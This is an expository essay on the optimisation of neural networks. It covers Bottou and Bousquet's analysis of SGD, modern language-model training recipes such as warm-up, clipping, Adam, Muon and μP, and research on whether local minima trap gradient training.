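In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet asked how accurately a learning method should minimise its training loss. They presented the paper in 2007 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which gave it a Test of Time award in 2018 (Facebook, 2018).

They started from a model's excess error, the amount by which its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest loss that any function could achieve. They split it into three parts:

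excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The approximation error is how much worse the best function in the chosen family of models does than the best possible function. A straight line fitted to a curve has some of this error however much data there is. The estimation error comes from using a limited set of examples, since the function that fits them best is usually not the one that does best on new data. The optimisation error comes from stopping training before the training loss reaches its minimum.

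This split makes LeCun's claim about rough optimisation more precise. Convex training can bring a kernel machine's optimisation error close to zero, but the approximation and estimation errors remain. A network with a larger optimisation error can still have a lower total error.

How precisely to minimise the training loss depends on whether examples or computing time run out first. In what Bottou and Bousquet call small-scale learning, examples run out first and computing time is plentiful, so there is no reason to leave any optimisation error. In large-scale learning, computing time runs out first, and minimising the training loss to the last decimal places leaves less time for new examples.

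They then compared ordinary gradient descent, which uses all n examples at every step, with SGD, which uses one. The amounts of computation below leave out constant factors. In them, d is the number of weights, ρ is how close the training loss has to come to its lowest value, the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and ν measures the noise in the gradient.

| | Gradient descent | SGD |
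|---|---|---|
| Cost of one step | n·d | d |
| Number of steps | κ·log(1/ρ) | ν·κ²/ρ |
| Total cost | n·d·κ·log(1/ρ) | d·ν·κ²/ρ |

The number of examples does not appear in the SGD column. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the loss is the average of (w − xᵢ)²/2 over n training numbers xᵢ. The best w is their mean. If SGD draws a number xₜ at random at step t and uses a learning rate of 1/t, its update is

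w ← w − (w − xₜ)/t.

This is the rule for updating a running average, so after t steps w is the mean of the t numbers drawn. The expected gap between its loss and the lowest loss is σ²/(2t), where σ² is the variance of the training numbers. If the variance is 1, 100 steps reduce this gap to 0.005, whether the training set has a thousand numbers or a billion. The accuracy of an opinion poll likewise depends on the size of its random sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. Gradient descent can find the exact mean in one step here, but with a billion numbers that step takes ten million times as much computation as the 100 steps of SGD.

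SGD loses this advantage when the target is very precise. If κ and ν are both 10, and we again ignore constant factors, SGD needs about a million single-example gradients to come within 0.001 of the lowest loss. Gradient descent needs about 69 steps, which means 69 million gradients for a training set of a million examples and 69 billion for a set of a billion. To come within 0.000001, SGD needs a billion gradients. Gradient descent needs only 138 steps, or 138 million gradients for the smaller set, which is about a seventh as many as SGD.

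Bottou and Bousquet argue that learning seldom needs precise optimisation, because the estimation error soon outweighs the remaining optimisation error. In their analysis, stochastic methods generalise best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) concludes from the same analysis that someone training with SGD should always use as many examples as possible, because a larger training set does not make each step slower.

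Their longer chapter, *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, tests the theory on a linear support vector machine that sorts news documents. The training set has 781,265 documents:

| Training method | Training time (seconds) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVMLight | 23,642 | 6.02% |
| SVMPerf | 66 | 6.03% |
| SGD | 1.4 | 6.02% |

SGD matched the accuracy of SVMLight and SVMPerf, which are designed for support vector machines, and ran 47 times faster than the better of the two. In a related test with a different loss, a second-order method reached ten digits of accuracy in under a minute, which SGD could not do. But the loss on the test documents had stopped falling long before that point, so the extra accuracy didn't help.

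Both the proof and these tests are about convex problems. The proof assumes that the model is linear in its weights, that the loss is convex with a single minimum, and that the curvature around that minimum is positive in every direction. A neural network generally violates the first two assumptions, and its minima can form flat valleys that violate the third. The general guarantee for SGD on non-convex losses doesn't depend on the number of examples either, but it ensures only a small gradient. The theory therefore explains why each step of training a network can take little compute, but it doesn't establish whether the steps lead to a low loss.

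The experiments also suggest that SGD is useful beyond neural networks. The critics distrusted SGD in networks, but it was the fastest way to train their preferred kind of model, the linear support vector machine. SGD needs little computation, which is a reason to use it whether or not the model is convex.

Classical bounds on estimation error are also a poor guide to how large a modern network should be. These bounds grow with the size of the model family. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), some networks in practical use have so many weights that this theory suggests learning should be impossible, yet they still learn.

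### What developers use now

The largest models of 2026 are far bigger than anything LeCun or Bottou and Bousquet had tested. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six language models, all trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The largest has about 379 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

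The main phase of its training took 450,000 steps, each with a mini-batch of about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. Computing one gradient by finite differences would take about 379 billion extra forward passes over a mini-batch, whereas backpropagation takes about as much computation as two. The model has 61 layers, far more than the "few" that LeCun thought backpropagation alone could handle, though its design and training differ greatly from those of 2007 models.

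One report cannot establish what every developer does. K2-Horizon's largest model is smaller than most of the four open-weight models its developers compare it with, and they note that developers of open-weight models rarely release the data and decisions behind them. Broader reviews are consistent with the report, however. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes first-order gradient methods, the family that includes SGD and Adam, as the cornerstone of modern training.

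Developers still use backpropagation and mini-batches, but they have changed the plain SGD update rule that Bottou and Bousquet analysed. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 optimisers on image and language models and found that plain SGD's performance collapsed on language models, which need a method that adapts the size of its steps.

### Does wide use show that the method is best?

A method that nearly everyone uses is not necessarily the best one available. In his 2007 talk, LeCun complained that convex methods were too popular, and anyone who judged by popularity then would have favored the support vector machine.

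The wide use of backpropagation is some evidence in its favour, because training a large model is so expensive that a developer with a clearly cheaper method would have a strong reason to switch. The success of these models also refutes the strongest form of the critics' case, that non-convex training is too unreliable for serious use. But developers can only choose among methods that someone has made to work at scale, and decades of work on software, chips and network designs have favoured backpropagation. Researchers also tend to drop designs that backpropagation trains badly, so a rival method would have to compete on networks selected for their compatibility with backpropagation.

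Adam has long been the standard gradient method, but Zhang and colleagues found it very sensitive to large learning rates. Muon and a newer method called MARS tolerated a wider range of settings and worked well on more kinds of network.

Wide use also doesn't show that training is easy or dependable, because the published models are the ones whose training succeeded. Before the main run, K2-Horizon's developers tested a range of learning rates on small models and used the results to set the rates for the large ones. During the run, they used an automatic monitor that could restart training or return it to an earlier checkpoint when the loss behaved abnormally. Such preparation and monitoring still depend on the researcher's skill, as Vapnik had complained.

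## The view that reliability comes from the training recipe

A third view in the dispute holds that training is dependable because of a long list of precautions, including K2-Horizon's learning-rate tests and loss monitor. The critics blamed the loss surface, and the defenders credited large networks and noisy steps that take little compute. Supporters of the third view credit the whole procedure, including the starting weights, network design, update rule and settings. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) report a test on small images in which a well-tuned recipe removed SGD's sensitivity to the scale of its starting weights. They call robustness to the start "a property of the full training pipeline, not of the optimizer name alone".

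### Starting weights that preserve the signal

Depth makes the scale of the starting weights critical. Sun (2020), in *Optimization for deep learning*, shows why with a longer version of the two-weight network, a chain of L weights that has to output 1. The slope for each weight is the error times the product of all the other weights. With 50 layers, that product is about 6 × 10¹⁴ if every weight is 2 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ if every weight is 0.5, so no single learning rate suits both cases.

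In a real layer, each unit adds up many inputs, so the right scale depends on how many there are. Suppose a unit computes z = Σ wⱼxⱼ over n inputs, and the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. The cross terms then cancel on average, which leaves

Var(z) = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

where E[x²] is the average squared input. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before. If that layer uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative sums into zero, it discards half of the average square, because its sums are equally likely to be positive or negative. So E[x²] is half the variance of the previous layer's sums, and

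Var(z in this layer) = (n · Var(w) / 2) · Var(z in the layer before).

The signal keeps its variance if the factor in brackets is 1, which requires Var(w) = 2/n. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and used it to train very deep ReLU networks from scratch.

Small errors in the scale of the starting weights compound from layer to layer. In a 50-layer ReLU network, starting weights that are 10% too large multiply the variance by 1.1² = 1.21 at every layer, or by about 13,800 over all 50 layers. Weights that are 10% too small multiply it by 0.81 per layer, which leaves about 0.00003 of it. The δ values of the backward pass go through much the same multiplications, so with the smaller weights the first layers get almost no gradient.

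An earlier rule by Glorot and Bengio tried to keep the signal's variance steady in both passes. In the forward pass a unit adds up its n_in inputs, so for units with a slope of about 1 the weight variance should be 1/n_in. In the backward pass it adds up the δ values of the n_out units it feeds, so the weight variance should be 1/n_out. They compromised on 2/(n_in + n_out). That suits S-shaped units near zero, but in a ReLU network with layers of equal width it halves the signal's variance at each layer, leaving about 10⁻¹⁵ of it after 50 layers.

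These formulas replaced what Vapnik had described as rules of thumb. Sun points out that anyone can find a scale that works for one network by trial and error, but that it may fail on the next. Dividing by the number of inputs removes most of that tuning. The oldest version of the rule, a variance of 1/n from the 1980s, would have helped Kolen and Pollack. For a unit with two inputs and a bias, it gives starting weights between −1 and 1, a much narrower range than those in which many of their runs failed.

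### Normalisation and skip connections

Good starting weights set the scale of the signal only at the first step, because training then changes the weights. Normalisation resets the scale throughout training. Batch normalisation takes each unit's values over a mini-batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a layer's weights are all 10% too large, the values and their standard deviation both grow by 10%, so the output stays the same and the 1.21-fold increase in variance does not compound from layer to layer. Backpropagation computes slopes through this operation as it does through any other layer.

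Researchers still disagree about why batch normalization helps so much. Its inventors thought it kept each layer's inputs from shifting as earlier layers learned. Sun reports later studies that found this effect had little to do with the method's success. Those studies credit the method with making the loss smoother and allowing larger learning rates.

Language models mostly use a simpler version that works on one token at a time, root mean square normalisation (RMSNorm). It divides each of the d numbers that represent a token by their root mean square:

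yⱼ = xⱼ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

This fixes the overall size but allows a single number to be much larger than the rest. If all the others are zero, the remaining one is √d, which is about 90 at a width d of 8,192. *K2-Horizon* suggests that such values could destabilise wide models. Four of its six models therefore normalise the numbers in separate groups, which lowers the largest possible value, and it reports substantially more stable training.

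Skip connections deal with a failure that remained even with good starting weights and batch normalisation. Around 2015, a 56-layer image network was less accurate than a 20-layer one of the same type even on the training images, so overfitting can't explain the gap. The deeper network had enough capacity to do as well, since it could have copied the 20 layers and used the other 36 to pass the signal on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

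A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the signal passes through by default. The block computes x + F(x), and F only has to learn a correction. In a chain with one unit per block, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′(x), where F′ is the slope of F. If F′ is 0.01 in each of 50 blocks, these factors multiply to about 1.6, compared with 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without the skip connections. Networks with this design, called ResNets, worked with 152 layers and cut the error on the ImageNet photographs to a record low.

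That calculation may not be the full explanation. Sun thinks the 56-layer network probably did not suffer from vanishing gradients, and lists several other possible benefits of skip connections. Skip connections can also make activations too large. If F(x) has the same variance as x and is independent of it, every addition doubles the variance, and 50 blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Normalising the input of each F prevents this, because each block then adds a roughly fixed amount of variance. The parts of the recipe depend on each other, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

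### Warm-up and clipping

The limit on the learning rate, 2 divided by the curvature, is often tightest at the start of training. Warm-up begins with a very small learning rate and raises it over the first few thousand steps. The early steps stay within the limit and tend to move the weights to a flatter region where the full rate is stable. All six *K2-Horizon* models began at one ten-thousandth of their peak rate and reached the peak after 3,000 to 4,500 steps. When the developers changed the largest model's data mixture partway through training, they warmed up the learning rate again for 1,000 steps.

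Gradient clipping protects against a single bad mini-batch. If the gradient g is longer than a threshold c, the program shortens it to length c and keeps its direction:

g ← min(1, c/|g|) · g

With c = 1, K2-Horizon's setting, a gradient of length 0.3 is unchanged and one of length 50 is divided by 50. Without clipping, a single step using the longer gradient could move the weights far from where hundreds of earlier steps had brought them. Clipping limits the damage but doesn't remove whatever caused the long gradient.

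### Adam and Muon

Plain SGD uses one learning rate for every weight. Adam in effect gives each weight its own. It keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.95 in language models, set how quickly past slopes fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady slope of 10 and another a steady slope of 0.001, Adam moves both by about η per step, while plain SGD moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. If a slope keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while √v does not, so the weight hardly moves.

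Muon applies a similar idea to a whole matrix of weights. It averages the gradients into a matrix M, as Adam does with m, and then evens out how strongly M acts in different directions:

W ← W − η · orth(M)

If M stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, orth(M) stretches both by about 1. The Newton–Schulz method approximates orth(M) with a short series of matrix multiplications, which takes less computation than calculating it exactly. Developers usually apply Muon to the hidden layers and keep Adam for the first and last layers.

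### Why plain SGD lags on language models, and when it does not

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, traced much of SGD's poor performance on language models to its learning rate. They tuned Adam and SGD with momentum on a model with 130 million weights, and SGD diverged at rates much above 0.5. Adam multiplies its running average of gradients by the learning rate divided by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and this multiplier was around 100 to 10,000 for most of training. SGD therefore took far shorter steps and ended about fifty times closer to its starting point.

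Language models need these large learning rates because their gradients are tiny compared with their weights, especially when a large mini-batch averages out the noise. Two irregularities in the gradients stop SGD from using such rates. First, the gradients of single layers spike, mostly early in training. Second, in the output layer, which has a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, common tokens get much longer gradients than rare ones. According to Glentis and colleagues' analysis, the squared length of a token's gradient early in training is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, so a token 10,000 times as common gets a gradient about 100 times as long. A learning rate high enough for the rare token is therefore far too high for the common one.

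They tested this explanation by clipping the two irregularities and nothing else. One clip limits how far any layer can move in a step, and the other limits the gradient for each output token. With both in place, SGD tolerated learning rates of 100 to 300. The losses below are on held-out text:

| Weights in the model | Adam | SGD | SGD with both clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 |
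| 350 million | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 |
| 7 billion | 2.21 | 3.48 | 2.26 |

With both clips, the gap between SGD and Adam on the largest model fell from 57% to 2.3%. With only one, SGD diverged at a learning rate of 5 or below. For 98% of the training period, the clips affected fewer than 100 of the 32,000 tokens. Still, limiting common tokens separately manually reproduces part of what Adam does, so the experiment is better evidence of why SGD fails than of whether plain SGD can work.

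Smaller mini-batches help plain SGD without any such repair. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights using SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor, a relative of Adam, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 text sequences. All four did best at batch size 1, where their losses were similar, and the differences between them grew with batch size.

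They also tried SGD without momentum, one sequence at a time, on larger models. With 1.3 billion weights, it matched AdamW, but SGD got the best of four learning rates while AdamW used GPT-3's published settings, because tuning it would have taken too much compute. On a model with 124 million weights, where they tuned the learning rate of every method, SGD did slightly worse. This second comparison is fairer, and plain SGD was still far from collapsing. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) also found that SGD can train language models as effectively as Adam on the same number of tokens, given a small batch and the right momentum and clipping.

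Marek and colleagues think the reason is the length of the steps. For a fixed amount of text, a larger batch means fewer steps, so each has to go further. In the bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, the steep direction rules out learning rates above 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, a hundred steps leave less than a ten-thousandth of the distance in the gentle direction, but ten steps leave 39%. A method that rescales each direction separately avoids this limit. The example leaves out noise, which is larger in small batches.

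In the same experiments, Adam with one sequence per step came close to its best loss at every learning rate and every β₁ and β₂ in the search. With large batches, the loss rose sharply as the settings moved away from their best values. Part of the sensitivity that people attribute to neural networks may therefore come from training them in large batches.

Developers use large batches because of the hardware. A processor is efficient only if it spends more time computing than moving data, and a cluster of thousands of processors needs millions of tokens per step to stay busy. Steps must also run one after another, and K2-Horizon's largest model would have needed 1.8 billion of them instead of 450,000 if it had trained on one sequence at a time. But its developers halved their planned batch size after tests on small models, in which the smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 3 to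 5%.

Batch size alone does not determine whether Adam or SGD works better. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam to SGD with momentum on text, images, molecules and the human genome. The advantage usually passed from SGD to Adam as the batch grew, but the batch size at which this happened varied widely. A transformer trained on the genome did better with Adam at every batch size, while a ResNet trained on photographs did better with SGD even at a batch size of 65,536.

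They then changed that ResNet step by step into a more recent design, ConvNeXt, and tuned both optimisers each time. The training losses after one pass through the photographs were:

| Network | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.13 | 5.34 |
| with layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 7.73 | 7.16 |
| and a smooth unit, GELU, instead of ReLU | 6.28 | 6.31 |
| and convolutions that treat each channel separately | 6.07 | 6.79 |
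| ConvNeXt | 5.96 | 6.88 |

Three changes to the network reversed the ranking. This is good evidence for the third view, because whether SGD works or Adam is better depends on the rest of the training recipe. Even the size of SGD's deficit on text varies. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues put it at 8% for a language model with 50 million weights, compared with 63% for Glentis and colleagues' smallest model. The models and data differ, but Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also clipped SGD's gradients and tuned its momentum. Using Adam for the output layer alone closed 69% of that gap, which is consistent with the finding about common and rare tokens.

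After the main phase of training, unmodified SGD can be enough. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that SGD matched and often beat AdamW when language models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the main phase, Adam keeps a practical advantage because it was more stable than SGD across the settings that Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tried.

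### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Trying twenty learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, so the settings have to come from smaller models. But the best learning rate usually changes with model size.

Maximal update parameterisation (μP) is a set of scaling rules intended to keep the best learning rate the same as width, the number n of units in a layer, changes. Suppose a hidden unit adds up n inputs, each of size about 1, using random starting weights of size about 1/√n. The terms partly cancel, so their sum has size about 1. The weight updates don't cancel in this way. For a single example, the slope of the loss with respect to weight j is δ·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input and δ is the slope with respect to the sum, so every weight's update pushes the sum in the same direction. With learning rate η, Adam moves each weight by about η, which changes the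 sum by about n·η.

At a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 0.26. At a width of 4,096, it is about 4.1, four times the size of the sum. Dividing the learning rate by 16, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to 0.26. The hidden layers therefore need a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

Other layers need other rules. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks up one row of a table and adds nothing up over the width, so its learning rate should stay constant. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, set out the differences for a transformer trained with AdamW. Their standard version already divides every learning rate by the width:

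| | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, embedding layer | 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate, normalisation layers | 1/n | constant |
| Variance of starting weights, output layer | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Scale of attention scores | 1/√d | 1/d |

Attention is the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, and d is the length of the lists of numbers it compares.

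In *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* (2021), Yang and colleagues tested the method on language models. They tuned a model with 40 million weights, transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Many developers of open models have since used some version of μP.

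Proof has lagged behind practice. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that, under μP, the best learning rate converges to a constant above zero as width grows, while under standard scaling it approaches zero. The proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than the ones people use.

The argument from aligned updates also fails for most of a real training run. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment while training language models and found that it matched the theory only briefly at the start. The theory assumes that the mini-batch is small compared with the layer's width. Their mini-batches had about a million tokens and their layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so each token's effect on its own sum was negligible compared with the effects of all the others.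 After that early phase, a wide layer needs weight changes of the same relative size as a narrow one, but μP makes them smaller.

They found that learning rates transfer well anyway if the developer also adjusts weight decay, the slight shrinking of the weights at each step. In AdamW, the shrinking and the updates eventually balance, and from then on the relative size of an update depends on √(η·λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Suppose a network is 16 times wider than the small model. μP divides η by 16, and if λ stays the same, the relative updates end up four times smaller. If the developer multiplies λ by 16, the relative updates end up the same size as in the small model. μP then only makes the start of training gentler, as a longer warm-up would. Kosson and colleagues could reproduce much of its benefit with a different warm-up schedule, though the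 replacement was less stable at high learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research that finds μP effective mainly early in training unless the weight decay changes too.

Kalra and Barkeshli tried all 16 combinations of the four changes in the table and found that nearly all the benefit came from the embedding layer. Raising its learning rate in the standard version made training smooth and the transfer about as good as with μP, while lowering it in μP brought the instabilities back. This is compatible with Kosson and colleagues' finding, despite appearing to contradict it, because the studies started from different baselines. Kosson and colleagues asked whether the hidden layers' learning rate should fall with width at all. Kalra and Barkeshli assumed it should, scaled the weight decay to match, and asked which of the remaining changes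 mattered.

The transfer does not always work. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, the transferred learning rate became clearly unstable at large sizes. Kalra and Barkeshli also note that the derivation assumes few steps compared with the width and a fixed amount of data, while real runs take very many steps and use more data for larger models. Nobody has fully explained why the transfer works as well as it does.

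Another approach is to fit a learning-rate rule to small experiments instead of deriving it from theory. *K2-Horizon*'s developers found that the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of weights used per token, excluding the first and last layers. They followed that rule from their 0.9-billion-weight model up to their largest. After rescaling, the loss curves of four models that differed almost tenfold in size were nearly identical. This is evidence of predictability, but only for models of similar design whose developers had tuned the rule themselves.

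### Is a method that needs this much care robust?

A critic can accept all of this and still object that a method that needs so many precautions is fragile by definition. A support vector machine, by comparison, needs only a kernel and a penalty. Even Sun, who is sympathetic to neural networks, compares them to "wild animals" that need proper tuning.

Specialists' mistakes give this objection some force. A published experiment had found that small batches train language models badly. Marek and colleagues repeated it and traced the result to a single setting, β₂, which the original experiment had kept at 0.95 for every batch size. At that value, a gradient's weight in Adam's average of squared gradients halves in about 14 steps, which cover a lot of text with large batches and very little with small ones. When they adjusted β₂ so that the weight halved over the same amount of text at each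 batch size, small batches did as well as large ones. Vapnik's remark about the art of the researcher still applies if specialists can draw the wrong conclusion because they overlooked one constant.

The reply is that people can write down these careful choices once and reuse them. People no longer tune the variance of the starting weights by hand, because software sets it automatically from a formula. Marek and colleagues' correction is also a formula, which gives the new β₂ from the old one and the ratio of the batch sizes. All six K2-Horizon models use the same β₁, β₂ and clipping threshold. Kolen and Pollack had asked only for published starting weights, whereas K2-Horizon's developers released their data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, so others can inspect or reuse the recipe.

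This answer is convincing for networks similar to those people developed the recipe on. For a new kind of network, or a much larger one, people have to test again which rules still hold, as the physics example shows. Training is far more robust than it was in 1990 for users with familiar tasks, but it still has no guarantee that holds without experiments, which is what the critics mean by robustness.

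## Whether bad local minima trap gradient training

The oldest explanation for unreliable training is that gradient descent gets stuck in bad local minima. Critics proved that such minima exist for some small training sets they constructed. These examples don't show how often training from random starting weights ends in a bad minimum, or whether this happens less often in larger networks.

### The argument from high dimensions

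Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points are the main obstacle to training large networks. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upward in every direction, and a network with more weights has more directions. Suppose, crudely, that a coin toss decides whether the loss curves up or down in each direction at a stationary point. A quarter of stationary points would then be minima in a network with two weights, but only about 1 in 10³⁰ in a network with 100.

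The coin-toss argument ignores how high the loss is. Physicists had studied random smooth functions of many variables and found that the share of downward directions at a stationary point rises with its height. In these functions, nearly all the high stationary points are saddles, and the minima lie close to the lowest value. Dauphin and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on downsampled images, using Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles, to find stationary points. Those with a higher loss had more downward directions. Many of the curvatures were close to zero, so the saddles sit on plateaus. A training run that crosses a plateau slowly can look as if it has reached a minimum.

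In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to connect a network's loss, which is not a random function, to one that is. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes its input times the weights along it if every unit on it is active. They then assumed that every path has its own independent random input, that paths switch on and off at random, and that a small set of distinct weights recurs evenly across the network, and they fixed the overall size of the weights. The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already proved that in a large spin glass the minima lie in a narrow band above the lowest energy, and that the number outside the band falls exponentially with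 size.

Choromanska and colleagues themselves called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic". An especially awkward consequence is that the training targets drop out of the simplified loss, so the loss is the same whatever the network has to learn. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) removed the restriction to ReLUs in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, but they too described the original assumptions as very strong.

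The experiments in the same paper are better evidence. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on 10-by-10-pixel images of handwritten digits. The spread of the final test losses shrank as the networks grew, even after rescaling. This supported a 2007 claim by LeCun, a co-author, that large networks give consistent results. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 at the smallest width to 0.41 at the largest, so finding the lowest training loss mattered less for performance on new data.

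Kawaguchi (2016), who pointed out the missing targets, proved a firmer result about a simpler model in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. Like the two-weight example, a deep linear network has several layers of weights but no non-linear functions. With squared error and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of its loss is global, at any depth and width. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends this result, under some conditions, to every differentiable convex loss, and notes that it can fail for a loss with a kink.

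Depth makes the saddles flatter. In the two-weight network, the loss at (0, 0) curves downward in the direction where both weights grow together. With a third weight, the output is w1·w2·w3 and the curvature at (0, 0, 0) is zero in every direction. If all the weights equal a small number a, the loss's slope along each weight is about −a in the two-weight network but only −a² in the three-weight one. If every weight starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.5, the weights reach 0.5 in 10 steps in the two-weight network and about 200 in the three-weight one. Kawaguchi proved that all linear networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles without any downward curvature.

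Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that units switch on and off independently of the inputs and weights. In a real ReLU network the switching depends on both, and the theorem fails.

### The straight-line test

Another approach is to look at networks that people have actually trained. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, took the starting weights w₀ and the final weights w₁ of a run and measured the loss along the straight line between them,

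L((1 − α)·w₀ + α·w₁), for α from 0 to 1.

They did this for seven models that performed well, including image classifiers and a language model. For most of them, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. For a convolutional network, there was a wide, low barrier near the start. For one generative model, the line ran through a second local minimum with a high loss, but SGD had gone around it.

This is evidence that a downhill path without barriers often exists, but training does not follow the straight line, and drawing it requires knowing where the run ends. Such a line can lead to a bad local minimum, as it does in Auer and colleagues' single-weight example, where the loss falls steadily as the weight moves from −1 to the minimum at −1.57. Goodfellow and colleagues also acknowledged a selection problem. They had looked only at models for which SGD worked, and it may work well only when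 it meets no obstacles.

Later studies weakened the test further. According to *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021), the loss is more likely to rise somewhere along the line between the initial and final weights when the weights have moved far. Large learning rates, batch normalisation and adaptive methods such as Adam, all common in modern training, make the weights move farther. A rise in loss along the line therefore does not necessarily mean that training met an obstacle.

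A flat stretch in the loss is also hard to interpret. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) traces it, in a simplified model, to the units' biases. If the weights and biases start near zero, then a tenth of the way along the line to their final values, the product of three layers' weights is a thousandth of its final value, while a bias in the last layer is a tenth of its final value. The biases therefore dominate the output, and the loss hardly changes until the product of the weights grows.

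### A student and a teacher with 17 units

Bad local minima are easier to identify when the best possible loss is known. In a teacher-student experiment, a fixed teacher network produces the targets, and a student network of the same type learns to match them. If the student has at least as many units as the teacher, zero loss is possible, so any local minimum with a higher loss is bad.

Safran and Shamir proved in 2018 that bad local minima exist for ReLU networks whose teacher has six or more units with perpendicular weight vectors. They ran gradient descent until it nearly stopped, then used a computer to bound the slope, the curvature and the curvature's rate of change tightly enough to guarantee a local minimum nearby.

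Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured how often training ends in bad local minima. Their teacher network sums the outputs of 17 ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The loss is an average over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't explain a failure. For most of the students, they solved equations for how the overlaps between student and teacher units change in the limit of very small steps, instead of training the networks directly. They checked that simulated networks behaved the same way.

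From 10,000 random starts, most students with 17 units stopped at one of a few distinct loss levels. Each level corresponds to a number of student units that point roughly opposite to a teacher unit. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each number of such units:

| Units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
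| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because some runs had more than four such units or did not settle.

Huang and colleagues' figures conflict in places. They write that nearly all runs succeed with 18 units, but their tables give success rates between 57% and 64%. For 19 units, a second table gives 77.5%, or 99.5% if the student's output weights are also trained. Their plot for 19 units shows final losses concentrated near zero, which favours the higher figure. In all the tables, most runs fail at equal width, and about a third or more still fail with one extra unit.

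### What holds the trap in place

A unit that points the wrong way stays that way because the other units compensate for it. In a simplified calculation, let z be the summed input of one teacher unit, which outputs ReLU(z), and suppose its counterpart in the student points the opposite way and outputs ReLU(−z). The student unit is active exactly when the teacher unit is inactive, so the student's total output is off by ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) = −z for every input. If z has a variance of 1, the loss is 0.5.

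Gradient descent pushes the wrong unit back towards the teacher's direction, but it pushes the 16 other units in that direction just as hard. Each of these is active for half of the inputs, so shifting it by ε adds about ε·z/2 to the output on average. Once each has shifted by about 1/8, together they have added 16 × 1/8 × z/2 = z, and the average error is gone. By then the wrong unit has covered only about an eighth of the distance to zero, and little gradient remains to move it further. The loss is about 0.03, because the other units are active for some of the wrong inputs. Shrinking or turning the wrong unit from here would bring back the average error and raise the loss.

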